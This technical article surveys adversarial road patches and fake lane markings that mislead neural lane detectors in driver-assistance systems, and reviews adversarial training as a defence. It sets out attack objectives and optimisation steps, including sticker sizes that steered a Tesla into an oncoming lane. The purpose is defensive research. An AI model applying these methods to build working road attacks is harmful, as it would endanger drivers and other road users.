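# Training lane detectors to resist adversarial road patches

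## Lane detectors, road patches and defence by training

A lane detector is a neural network that takes an image of the road and returns the positions of the lane lines. Driver-assistance systems use those positions for automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Because the steering follows the detected lines, anything on the asphalt that shifts them can also change the car's path. Researchers have exploited this with road patches, which are printed or painted areas whose pattern an algorithm has optimised to mislead the network, and with fake markings, which imitate lane lines.

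One family of defences changes how the network is trained, without altering the camera or the steering software. Developers train it on images that contain patches, dirt or false lines, labelled with the correct lane positions, so that it will still detect the correct lines when similar things appear on the road. A network trained this way may resist the patches used in training but still fail against one that an attacker designs later.

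### From camera frame to steering command

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps of a typical lane-centring system. Software first crops the camera frame to the stretch of road that contains the lane lines. The detector finds points along those lines, and a later step fits smooth curves to the points. Many detectors also use information from earlier frames, since lane lines barely change shape from one frame to the next. The system then plots a desired path, usually midway between the left and right lines, and a controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Some controllers use PID control, which reacts to the car's present and past distance from the path, while others use model predictive control, which predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses the steering that fits the path best.

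The last step limits how fast the steering can move. In the production system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. If one corrupted frame causes the controller to command a 90-degree turn, the steering moves by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, and at 72 km/h the car drifts by about 0.3 millimetres. An attack therefore has to mislead the detector over many consecutive frames, while the camera's view changes as the car moves.

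Detectors differ in the form of their output. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish four designs. A segmentation network labels every pixel as lane line or background, which costs a lot of computation and leaves a later step to extract the lines. Row-wise classification relies on the fact that a lane line normally crosses each row of the image only once, so the network picks the likeliest position in each row; one such network processes more than 300 frames per second, against 75 for a segmentation network of similar accuracy. Anchor-based networks start from straight candidate lines and predict how far the real line departs sideways from each candidate. Curve-fitting networks output the coefficients of a curve directly, for instance the four numbers *a* to *d* in

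$$x = ay^3 + by^2 + cy + d,$$

where *y* is the height in the image and *x* the horizontal position. This is light enough for a device like a smartphone, but the survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024) still rated the curve methods as weaker, because networks have difficulty learning the coefficients. A more recent list, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, adds keypoint networks, which find scattered points on the lines and then group them into lanes.

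Mass-market cars still steer by lane lines. Toyota (2026) states that its lane-centring function, Lane Tracing Assist, activates only when it detects lane markers. Kia's manual page *Lane Following Assist (LFA)* describes a system that centres the car using lane markings or a vehicle ahead. European Union rules have required emergency lane-keeping assistance in all newly registered cars since 7 July 2024, the date given in TÜV Nord's *improving safety as standard* (2022).

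OpenPilot, the open-source driver-assistance software on which Sato and colleagues tested their patches, has moved away from this design. In 2021 its maker, comma.ai, began shipping models that drive without using lane lines. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, the 2026 version, list lane lines among the outputs "only used for visualization"; a separate network, trained in a learned simulator, chooses the driving actions. A patch aimed at today's OpenPilot would have to disturb those actions directly. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated this kind of attack on version 0.9.7 by writing errors into the network's desired curvature, which sets how sharply the car turns. They took the size of the errors from earlier patch experiments, so it is still unknown whether a printed patch would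 produce such errors in the newer network.

### Optimised patches and fake markings

The best-known road patch is the dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues, a grey pattern that looks like dirt on a road repair and leaves the true lane lines visible. They calculated the pattern from the network's weights and gradients, so the attack is white-box.

A fake marking needs no such access. In 2021 Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, misled a Tesla Model S, running software from 2018, with small stickers. They reverse-engineered the car's firmware just far enough to locate two things in the graphics processor's memory: the camera image that went into the lane detector and the lane image that came out. The network in between remained a black box. They then drew pale strips into the camera image and recorded the effect on the output. Eight numbers described each arrangement, among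 them the length, width, position, rotation and added brightness of the strips. A search algorithm looked for the arrangement *x* with the highest score

$$S(x) = \frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}.$$

The numerator sums the strength of the false lane over the pixels of the output, and the denominator sums the brightness that the strips add to the camera image. A strip therefore scores high if it produces a clear false lane but a driver would hardly notice it. Across five scenes, the best strips were 1 to 5 centimetres wide and 59 to 133 centimetres long. Scores were highest on clean ground, while dirty ground required brighter strips.

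The effect also appeared on a real road. A white sticker 1 centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long made the car detect a false lane as it approached from 15 metres to 3 metres away. At a crossroads, where the real lines stop, the car, steering itself at more than 40 km/h, followed such a false lane 5.1 metres sideways into the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, stressed that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

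Jing and colleagues attributed the failure to over-sensitivity, since the detector accepted as a lane line a strip far thinner than any real one. They suggested, among other remedies, adding images with such strips to the training data so that the network could learn to tell them from real lines. However, Sato and Chen point out in *WIP*, a 2022 workshop paper, that lane centring is generally not designed for crossroads without lane lines. The experiment is good evidence that a production network was too sensitive, but weaker evidence about a road whose own lines are intact.

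Fake lane markings and road patches can both be optimised, as the search for the best strip shows. A fake marking looks like a poor lane line, whereas a patch's pattern need not resemble a line at all. This difference probably matters for training, because a detector that has learned to ignore thin, pale strips may also begin to miss worn but real markings. Training against patches of optimised dirt carries less of this risk.

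### How the experiments keep score

Most lane-detection research measures performance with two scores from a 2017 competition, the TuSimple Lane Detection Challenge. Accuracy compares a detected line with the true line at a fixed set of heights *H* in the image. A point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line, and accuracy is the share of correct points:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \text{tp}_i ,$$

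where tp<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct point and 0 otherwise.

The F1 score counts whole lines. A detected line is a hit if its accuracy reaches 0.85, so with 20 heights a line needs 17 correct points. Precision is the share of detected lines that are hits, recall is the share of true lines that the network found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a road has four lines and the network returns two, both correct, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.67.

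Sato and Chen object that nobody has justified the 20-pixel and 0.85 thresholds. A detected line more than 20 pixels from the true one can still keep a car centred if the two are parallel, and an error close to the car matters more than one far ahead. The scores also give the lines of neighbouring lanes the same weight as the two that the car follows. For these reasons, a network's rank on images can differ from its rank in simulated driving.

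Driving tests use lateral deviation, the distance in metres that the car moves sideways. Sato and Chen measure it between a simulated run with the attack and one without, because the human drivers in their recordings did not always keep to the middle of the lane. Other work, such as *AD$^2$* (2026), a simulation study of attacks on driving networks, measures it from the lane centre. The two measurements agree only if the car would have driven exactly in the centre without the attack.

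The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases that meet a failure criterion, which differs between studies. Sato and colleagues require the car to deviate within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time, by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The highway distance is enough for a centred car to touch the line of a 3.6-metre lane. Other experiments count a success when the image score falls or a false line appears, but these results are weak evidence of where the car would have gone.

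Sato and Chen applied the highway criterion to one network of each design. They tested attacks to the left and to the right on each of 20 recorded highway drives. The control software from an older version of OpenPilot steered a simulated car using the detected lines. An attack counts as successful in the table only if the car moved to the intended side. The column for unattacked driving gives the share of cases in which the car strayed more than 0.735 metres from the human driver's path.

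| Design | Network | Published accuracy | Strays without attack | Optimised patch succeeds | Drawn line succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SCNN | 96.53% | 30% | 78% | 58% |
| Row-wise | UltraFast | 95.87% | 25% | 75% | 83% |
| Anchor-based | LaneATT | 95.63% | 20% | 78% | 90% |
| Curve-fitting | PolyLaneNet | 88.62% | 5% | 48% | 30% |

None of these networks was trained to resist attacks. On two of them, a plain white line was more effective than the white-box patch, even though the search that placed the line had no access to the network's weights. Fake markings are therefore at least as pressing a problem for training as optimised patches. The curve-fitting network resisted best despite its low accuracy. However, only one network of each design was tested, so it is unclear how much of each result is due to the design and how much to the particular network.

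### Why training became the proposed remedy

Sato and colleagues tested five defences that filter the image before it reaches the detector and need no retraining: JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of colour levels, added random noise, median blurring, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. When each filter was weak enough for the car to stay in its lane in every ordinary scenario, the patch still succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases. Stronger settings reduced the attack's success but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. The researchers suspected that such filters mainly disrupt changes too faint for people to see, whereas a road patch consists of large, visible shapes that survive blurring and compression.

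Sato and colleagues also considered adding a second source of lane information. Laser scanners can detect lane markings by their reflections, but they cost at least $4,000 per car at the time. Detailed maps need constant upkeep for every road. Retraining adds no hardware to the car, but nobody had yet adapted adversarial training to lane detectors. The team left that to future work, along with new defences designed specifically for lane detection.

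Ordinary training, in the notation of Zhang and colleagues, searches for the network weights θ that make the average error as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{I}),\ \mathbf{loc}_{gt}\big).$$

Here **I** is a road image, f<sub>θ</sub>(**I**) and **loc**<sub>gt</sub> are the network's predicted lane positions and the true ones, and the loss 𝓛 measures the error. In each round of adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters the image to make the current network fail. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the network returns the true positions for the altered image. The next round needs a new attack because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer work.

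Augmentation alters the training images with a fixed or random rule instead of an attack algorithm. The rule pastes dirt onto the road, hides part of a lane line or draws a stray strip, regardless of the network's current weaknesses. This takes much less computation, but it covers only the disturbances that the developers thought to include.

Either method produces a hardened detector, and the result of testing it depends on which patch the tester uses. A static patch is made against the original detector and used unchanged on the hardened one. A re-optimised patch comes from an attacker who knows the defence and runs the optimisation again on the hardened detector. The static test is easier to pass, since a patch can lose its effect merely because the weights have changed. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports both kinds of test on a lane defence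 that detects attacks. Its detection rates dropped slightly when the attacker accounted for the defence.

Sato and Chen tested lane detectors with patches made for other networks. When PolyLaneNet was the detector, a white-box patch made for UltraFast pushed the car out of its lane, to either side, in 48% of cases, while a patch made for PolyLaneNet itself did so in 78%. Testing PolyLaneNet with only the UltraFast patch would therefore have overstated its resistance by 30 percentage points.

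A fresh attack can also mislead the tester. The drawn lines that the search produced for PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48% of cases, while lines made for LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet in 90%. The search aimed at PolyLaneNet had missed a weakness in it. A low success rate for a re-optimised patch may therefore be due to a poor search as much as to a strong detector.

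## How a road patch is optimised and placed inside training

Adversarial training depends on a good attack as much as testing does, because a network trained on weak patches learns to resist only weak patches. The most thorough published search for road patches takes so much computation that a developer could hardly repeat it for every training image, so most patch training uses a weaker method that needs less computation.

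### The min-max objective

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, set out an objective for training image classifiers against patches. Adapted to a lane detector, with the camera's view added, it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{P},\,p,\,v}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathbf{I}}),\ \mathbf{loc}_{gt}\big)\Big],\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{I}}=(1-m_{p,v})\odot\mathbf{I}+m_{p,v}\odot T_{p,v}(\delta).$$

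As before, **I** is a road image, **loc**<sub>gt</sub> the true lane positions, f<sub>θ</sub> the detector with weights θ, and 𝓛 the lane loss. 𝔼 is the average over the training images. The patch's pattern δ must belong to the set 𝒫 of allowed patterns, for instance grey ones only. The patch's position on the road is *p*, and the view *v* is the camera's distance, sideways offset and angle. T<sub>p,v</sub> warps the pattern into the camera's perspective. The mask m<sub>p,v</sub> is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so **Ĩ** is the road image with the patch pasted in.

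The inner step (max) keeps the weights fixed and searches for the pattern, position and view that give the largest lane loss. The outer step (min) then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Rao and colleagues also leave half of each training batch unpatched, so the objective also includes the ordinary loss on clean images.

To improve a pattern, the attack algorithm calculates how the loss would change if each pixel of the patch became slightly brighter. It moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss:

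$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{P}}\big[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big].$$

The symbol Π<sub>𝒫</sub> means that the algorithm then brings the pattern back into the allowed set. Each step takes one gradient pass, which is a forward run through the network to get the loss and a backward run to get the gradient.

The formula gives the attacker too much freedom because it allows the most harmful pattern to be chosen separately for each frame. A printed pattern stays the same as the car drives towards it, so a single pattern has to work along the whole approach.

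### The dirty road patch as an inner step

Sato and colleagues' dirty road patch attack optimises a single pattern for the car's whole approach to the patch. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's driver-assistance system and one recording of a drive along the unpatched target road.

The attack software first projects each camera frame into a bird's-eye view, where a metre of road has the same length in pixels everywhere. It pastes the patch at the same place on the road in every frame and projects the result back into the driver's perspective. The lane detector and the controller process this patched frame and produce a steering angle. A motion model that treats the car as a bicycle then calculates where the steering would take the car by the next frame. The software shifts and rotates the next bird's-eye image to match, so the camera's view follows the car off course. The shifted images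 are missing some of their edges, but the cropped stretch of road that the detector uses stays complete.

Ideally the attack would maximise the steering angle itself, but the controller's calculations are generally not differentiable. Sato and colleagues therefore used the slope of the desired path. Their lane-bending objective adds up the slopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{d\in D_t}\nabla\rho_t(d).$$

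Here ρ<sub>t</sub>(*d*) is the sideways position of the path at point *d* ahead of the car in frame *t*, D<sub>t</sub> is the set of such points, and *T* is the number of frames. Raising or lowering the sum bends the path to one side or the other. An exact formula fits the path to the lane points, so the software can trace the slope back to the patch's pixels.

The patch looks smaller in frames taken from farther away. The software maps the gradients from all frames into the bird's-eye view and averages them, weighting each frame by the number of patch pixels it shows. It then updates the pattern with this average and restarts the drive.

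After each update, several limits make the pattern look like dirt. The attack may only brighten an asphalt-coloured base, without adding colour, and the result must stay darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covers a lane line, the software redraws the line in its original place. This also helps training, because the original labels remain correct for the patched image. A fixed share of the pixels, half in the main tests, keeps the base colour, and a penalty with weight λ discourages strong brightening.

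The lane-bending objective does not quite fit the min-max formula, because the attack maximises the bend in the path while the training step minimises the error at every labelled point. A developer could use the lane loss for both steps, but the search would then partly optimise for errors that barely affect the steering, such as those in neighbouring lanes.

### Tests on OpenPilot

Sato and colleagues attacked the lane detector of OpenPilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. They chose 40 ten-second clips of recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads, and attacked each to the left and to the right, for 80 scenarios in total. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and began 7 metres ahead of the car. An attack succeeded if, within 2.5 seconds, the car reached the deviation thresholds given earlier. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios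 with the strongest penalty on brightness and in all of them with two weaker penalties. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

The patterns also worked from views not predicted during optimisation. When random errors put the car about a metre away from its expected track, 95% of attacks still succeeded. A patch split into eight separate pieces, covering about half of the area, succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier trial by the same team, using patches that left the lane lines uncovered. In three highway scenarios, these pushed the car out of its lane within 0.9 to 1.3 seconds.

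The experiments tested the printed patch and the moving car separately. For the main study, the team printed the road and a patch at a scale of 1:12 and pointed OpenPilot's own camera at them. The system's planned steering angle was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. On a real Toyota, they fed a simulated attack into the lane detector's output, and the car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs. The evidence for each part of the attack is good, but nobody drove a real car over a full-size printed patch.

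The team compared the attack with two simpler ones covering the same area of road to find out how much the simulated drive contributed. The first optimised a pattern for a single frame with the same lane-bending objective, while randomly shifting the patch and changing the viewing angle. The second drew a straight white line 10 centimetres wide, trying every pair of end points at 20-centimetre spacing.

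| Length of patch area | Dirty road patch succeeds | Single-frame patch succeeds | Drawn line succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Adding random views did not make up for leaving out the drive. At least for a detector like OpenPilot's, training only on single-frame patches would therefore mean training against a much weaker attack than it might meet. Drawn lines were also less effective against OpenPilot than against the four research networks discussed earlier, two of which were more vulnerable to lines than to patches. OpenPilot's network carries information over from previous frames and the research networks do not, which may explain part of the difference.

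### The cost of a new patch for every image

In a later comparison of the four research networks, Sato and Chen, in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, ran 200 iterations to make each dirty road patch. Suppose a developer trains a detector for 100 epochs, or complete rounds, over 3,082 road images, and makes a new patch for every image in every epoch. Even if each iteration used only one frame, the attack would take

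$$100 \times 3{,}082 \times 200 = 61{,}640{,}000$$

gradient passes, or about 62 million. Ordinary training takes 308,200. At an assumed speed of 100 gradient passes per second, ordinary training would finish in less than an hour and the attack would need another week.

Simulating the drive multiplies the computation again. OpenPilot's detector processes 20 frames per second, so the 2.5 seconds in which the attack must succeed contain 50 frames. With 50 frames in each iteration, the total rises to about 3.1 billion gradient passes, or almost a year at the same speed. The simulation must also process the frames of one drive in order, because each frame depends on the steering computed from the previous one.

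Suitable data are scarce too. The attack needs continuous recordings, and Sato and Chen point out that CULane, a well-known lane dataset, has none. For their own tests, human annotators marked the lane lines in the first frame of each of 100 recorded drives. In a side experiment, Sato and Chen trained the four networks further on another 100 drives without patches, using OpenPilot's detections as labels. The car then generally steered better on ordinary roads, but new patches pushed it further off course than before, so training on more road images evidently does not by itself make a detector resist patches.

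Reusing a pool of patches avoids most of the computation needed to optimise them. Making 1,000 patches with 200 single-frame iterations each takes 200,000 gradient passes, fewer than ordinary training takes. Even if every patch were optimised over a 50-frame drive, the pool would take only 10 million passes.

### Patch pools and the choice of position

The patches in a pool stay the same while the network's weights change. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) warns that a network easily overfits to a fixed or rarely updated set, learning to ignore those patterns while remaining vulnerable to others. In *AdROD* (2026), a study of object detection for driving, a detector trained on patches for people did much worse against stop-sign patches than one trained on stop-sign patches. A pool of grey dirt patterns might likewise give little protection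 against a differently shaped or brighter pattern on the road.

The position of the patch matters as well. Rao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing it on two sets of 32-pixel-wide images, CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). Their 8-by-8-pixel patches stayed out of the centre of the image. They trained some networks with patches in a fixed or random position. For others, the attack also tried moving the patch two pixels after each change to its pattern, either in one random direction or in all four, and kept the move that raised the loss most.

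The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified when a new attack optimised both the patch's pattern and its position against that network. The equal-compute columns repeat the comparison with 50 forward passes for each patch used in training, since trying out moves takes extra passes.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR10 | GTSRB | CIFAR10, equal cost | GTSRB, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
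| None | 100% | 98.8% | – | – |
| Random pattern, random position | 99.9% | 79.9% | – | – |
| Optimised pattern, fixed position | 85.1% | 93.9% | 76.9% | 91.6% |
| Optimised pattern, random position | 63.3% | 16.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| Optimised pattern, one trial move | 62.8% | 10.4% | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Optimised pattern, four trial moves | 45.1% | 10.6% | 56.5% | 23.2% |

Training with patches in a fixed position gave little protection against patches that could move. Searching for the most damaging position sometimes worked better than random placement, but for the same amount of computation, random placement was the best choice on CIFAR10 and a fairly good one on GTSRB. None of the location-optimised patches used in training increased error on unpatched images.

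The protection also depended on how many iterations the attack ran for in testing. Training with random positions used 25 iterations per patch. In one set of tests on CIFAR10, the resulting network misclassified 18% of images after attacks of 100 iterations and 57% after attacks of 1,000.

On a road, the attacker has fewer positions to choose from, because the patch must lie flat on the asphalt ahead of the car. Random distances and sideways offsets probably cover many of them. Varying the position also matters because, if the patch always lay midway between the lane lines, the network could learn to infer the lines from the patch's edges. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu et al., 2025) places patches at random for the same reason in object detection, where a patch at a fixed place on an object gives away the object's outline.

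### Rectangles and evolving pools

Another way to save computation is to search for the position first and the pattern afterwards. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) does this in its rectangular occlusion attack. The attack slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then optimises the pattern inside the rectangle. A faster version calculates the gradient of the whole image once and tries the rectangle only at the 10 or 30 positions where the gradient is largest.

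Wu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier with these rectangles and tested it on 40 stop signs with optimised stickers. It recognised more than 90% of them, or about 85% when trained with the faster search. It also recognised every stop sign without stickers. The stickers were not shaped like the training rectangle, so the protection extended to a kind of patch not used in training. Forty signs are a small sample, and the stickers were digital.

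The method assumes that an optimised pattern will harm the detector in the same positions as a grey rectangle. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) cites earlier evidence that position and pattern are closely linked, which makes this assumption doubtful. A grey rectangle also hardly shows on grey asphalt, so the search would probably favour positions where it hides a lane line. The network would then learn to cope with missing lines, which is useful but differs from learning to ignore dirt between intact lines.

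Metzen and colleagues addressed the main weakness of a fixed pool by updating it during training. Their meta adversarial training stores up to 1,000 patterns, which start as pieces cut from training images. For each new image, the algorithm draws five stored patterns at random and picks the one that causes the highest loss. It improves a copy of this pattern with five gradient steps against the current network, and the network trains on the image with the improved pattern. The stored pattern Ξ then moves a quarter of the way towards the improved one, ξ:

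$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi,\qquad \sigma=0.25.$$

The next attack that uses this pattern therefore needs only a few steps, because the pattern is already adapted to a recent version of the network. Each stored pattern also keeps its own step size and its own target class, which is the class the network should output if the attack succeeds. Without these differences, many patterns might converge on the same weakness.

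On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs 64 pixels wide, the strongest patches cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 55% to 2%. After meta adversarial training, accuracy was 59% without patches and 53% with the strongest ones, although the patches covered about 14% of the image. When the pool of training patches began as random noise, accuracy under the strongest attack was only 23%, because the network had not learned to resist patterns that began as pieces of real images. A lane developer should probably start part of the pool from photographs of real dirt and road repairs.

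Metzen and colleagues also tested a traffic-light detector on driving images. They measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that aren't there. Patches lowered the ordinary detector's score from 0.41 to 0.09. A detector trained with an evolving pool of ten patterns still scored 0.41 on clean images and scored 0.38 with patches. Detecting traffic lights is closer to lane detection than classifying photographs is, but the patches covered less than half a percent of the image, and a 36-metre road patch covers far more.

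In the example of 3,082 images and 100 epochs, five gradient steps per image in each epoch require about 1.5 million gradient passes, plus the same number of forward passes to choose the patterns. Making every patch from scratch would take roughly 40 times as many gradient passes. A lane detector usually has no object classes to use as targets, so a developer would need other targets, perhaps left and right bends of different sharpness.

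### Methods since 2025

More recent work, mostly in object detection, has further reduced the compute needed for the inner step. *IPG* (2025) speeds up generating a pool of patches by up to 11.1 times. It optimises each patch on a random subset of images, then continues with the same patch on a new subset, rather than using the entire dataset. Changing the subset also keeps the patch from depending too closely on particular images.

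The *PBCAT* method of Li and colleagues computes the gradients for the network's weights and the patch in a single backward pass. It repeats each batch eight times so that the patch can develop, and cuts the number of epochs by the same factor to keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training. The method divides each patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds noise of at most 4 out of 255 brightness levels across the whole image.

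Li and colleagues tested person detectors with white-box patches generated separately against each defence. Under attack, average precision was 37.3% for an ordinary detector and 77.6% for the hardened one. On clean images, hardening lowered it from 96.2% to 95.4%. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training with faint noise alone. It started from a network already adversarially trained on a large set of photographs, a step Li and colleagues consider necessary for object detectors.

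Square patches without the noise gave no protection, and the score of 35.4% was slightly below the ordinary detector's. Doubling the side length of the training patches lowered the score under attack from 78.3% to 63.4%, possibly because a large unrestricted patch destroys too much of the object. Both results are a concern for lane detectors, because road patches are large. The limits on a dirty road patch may reduce the problem, since they keep the lane lines visible and the changes darker than the lines.

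*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) also uses pools of patches, but replaces them as training proceeds. The detector trains on a first set of patches, an attacker optimises a second set against the hardened detector, and the detector then trains on those. During training, each object carries a patch with a certain probability. If that probability is too high, the detector begins to treat the patch as part of the object and detects objects that are not there. A lane detector could develop a similar error if nearly every training road had a patch, so a good share of the images should stay clean. Generating a pool of 1,000 single-frame patches ten times during training would take 2 million gradient passes, which is a manageable amount of computation.

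## Training on small changes across the whole image

Training on images in which every pixel has been changed by an amount too small to notice takes much less computation than training on optimised patches. Bond and Lingg (2022), two researchers at General Motors, trained a lane detector this way in *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*. An attacker could not paint such changes on a road, because they also cover the sky and the other cars, and would have to alter the image inside the car's computer. The experiment is therefore relevant to road patches only if resistance to faint changes carries over to visible ones, which Bond and Lingg did not test.

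### The network and its scores

The detector is a segmentation network with two branches that have the same design but separate weights. Each is built on ResNet-101, a widely used 101-layer image network. One branch labels every pixel as lane line or background. The other gives each pixel a position in an abstract space, and is trained to place pixels from the same line close together and pixels from different lines far apart. Grouping nearby positions then separates the lane pixels into individual lines.

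Bond and Lingg scored the first branch by its F-measure, an F1 score that counts pixels instead of whole lines. This is stricter than the TuSimple version, which allows an error of 20 pixels. Lane lines are thin, so a prediction a few pixels off can miss most of a line. A score around 0.6 therefore does not mean that the network overlooks 40% of the lines.

For the separated lines they used the symmetric best Dice score, or SBD. The Dice overlap of two regions *A* and *B* is

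$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

SBD pairs each predicted region with the true region it overlaps most and averages the overlaps. It then repeats this starting from the true regions and takes the lower of the two averages. The background counts as a region, so even a useless output scores above zero.

### One gradient step per image

The training method comes from a 2020 technique for image classifiers called Fast is Better than Free. For every training image **I**, it runs three lines:

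$$\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & \delta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)\\
2.\quad & \delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathbf{I}+\delta),\mathbf{loc}_{gt})\big)\big]\\
3.\quad & \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathbf{I}+\delta),\mathbf{loc}_{gt})
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 adds a random change δ of at most ε to every pixel. Line 2 applies the gradient step from patch optimisation once, to the whole image, and cuts back any change larger than ε. Line 3 updates the weights θ, at learning rate η, using only the altered image.

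Single-step training needs a random start. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *SegPGD* that a network trained on attacks that take one step from the clean image usually resists only single-step attacks. Its gradients near the training images become misleading, so a single step finds few harmful changes, but an attack that takes several steps still succeeds. Starting from a random point made single-step training of classifiers about as effective as training with many steps.

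The method needs one extra gradient pass per image in each epoch, compared with 200 to make a new single-frame patch.

### The TRADES term

In a second version, Bond and Lingg added TRADES, a penalty that also comes from work on classifiers. It penalises the network for giving different outputs on two nearly identical images, whether or not either output is correct. They applied it only to the branch that labels pixels, because that branch outputs probabilities, which TRADES can compare directly.

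The calculation starts from the image **I**′ that the single-step attack has already altered. It adds a trace of random noise and then takes ten steps of size ε/10, each in the direction that makes the network's output differ more from its output on **I**′. The result, **I**″, stays within ε of **I**′, so it may differ from the original image by up to 2ε. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{inst}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{seg}}(\mathbf{I}')\,\|\,f_{\text{seg}}(\mathbf{I}'')\big).$$

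The first two terms are the ordinary losses of the two branches. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight β was only 0.00002, but the divergence is summed over an output of 320 by 180 pixels. The equivalent weight for a classifier with a single output would be a little over 1, at the lower end of the range recommended in the TRADES paper.

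### Results on TuSimple

Bond and Lingg divided the labelled TuSimple images into 3,082 for training, 181 for validation and 363 for testing. They set ε to 8/255 in both training and testing. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so 8/255 is a change of about 4 out of 255 brightness levels instead of the usual 8.

The test attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient step of line 2. It took 20 steps of size 2/255. The attack used each trained network's own gradients to compute new changes against that network, much as a test with a re-optimised patch would. Bond and Lingg trained about 600 networks, varying the method and the number of epochs. For each method, they tested the network that did best on the validation images.

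| Training | Epochs | F, clean | F, attacked | SBD, clean | SBD, attacked | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 7.3 |
| Single-step | 140 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 27.0 |
| Single-step with TRADES | 100 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 22.8 |

The attack typically made the standard network label the whole image as one lane line. In a scene with three lines, that single region matches the background almost perfectly and the lines hardly at all, which gives an SBD of about 0.25. The standard network's SBD of 0.21 is close to this useless result. Under attack, the hardened networks kept more than 80% of their F-measure on clean images and about 90% of their SBD.

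The paper's abstract reports scores from two networks as if they described one model. The clean SBD of 0.85 comes from the network trained with TRADES, and the attacked F-measure of 0.49 comes from the one trained without it. This makes little difference, because the two networks have nearly equal scores on both measures.

The table shows a shorter training time with TRADES only because its best network needed fewer epochs. Over 100 epochs on one graphics card, training took an average of 9 hours with the standard method, 20 with single steps and 23 with TRADES added.

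### How strong the test was

Twenty steps may be too few to find the worst change for a segmentation network. Gu and colleagues attacked a network that other researchers had adversarially trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. After 100 steps, the overlap between its predicted and true regions was close to zero. They attribute the slow progress to the loss, which averages over all pixels. Pixels that are already wrong have large losses and dominate the gradient, so much of the attack goes into making them more wrong. Their method, SegPGD, first gives more weight to pixels that are still correct, then gradually moves towards equal weights.

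*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) used its own set of attacks to show that existing ones severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks, and that some earlier adversarial training had given no protection. Bond and Lingg checked how performance changed with the number of steps and found that the loss levelled off after a few. This is somewhat reassuring, but an attack can also level off because it is concentrating on the wrong pixels, so the attacked scores of 0.48 and 0.49 are best read as upper estimates.

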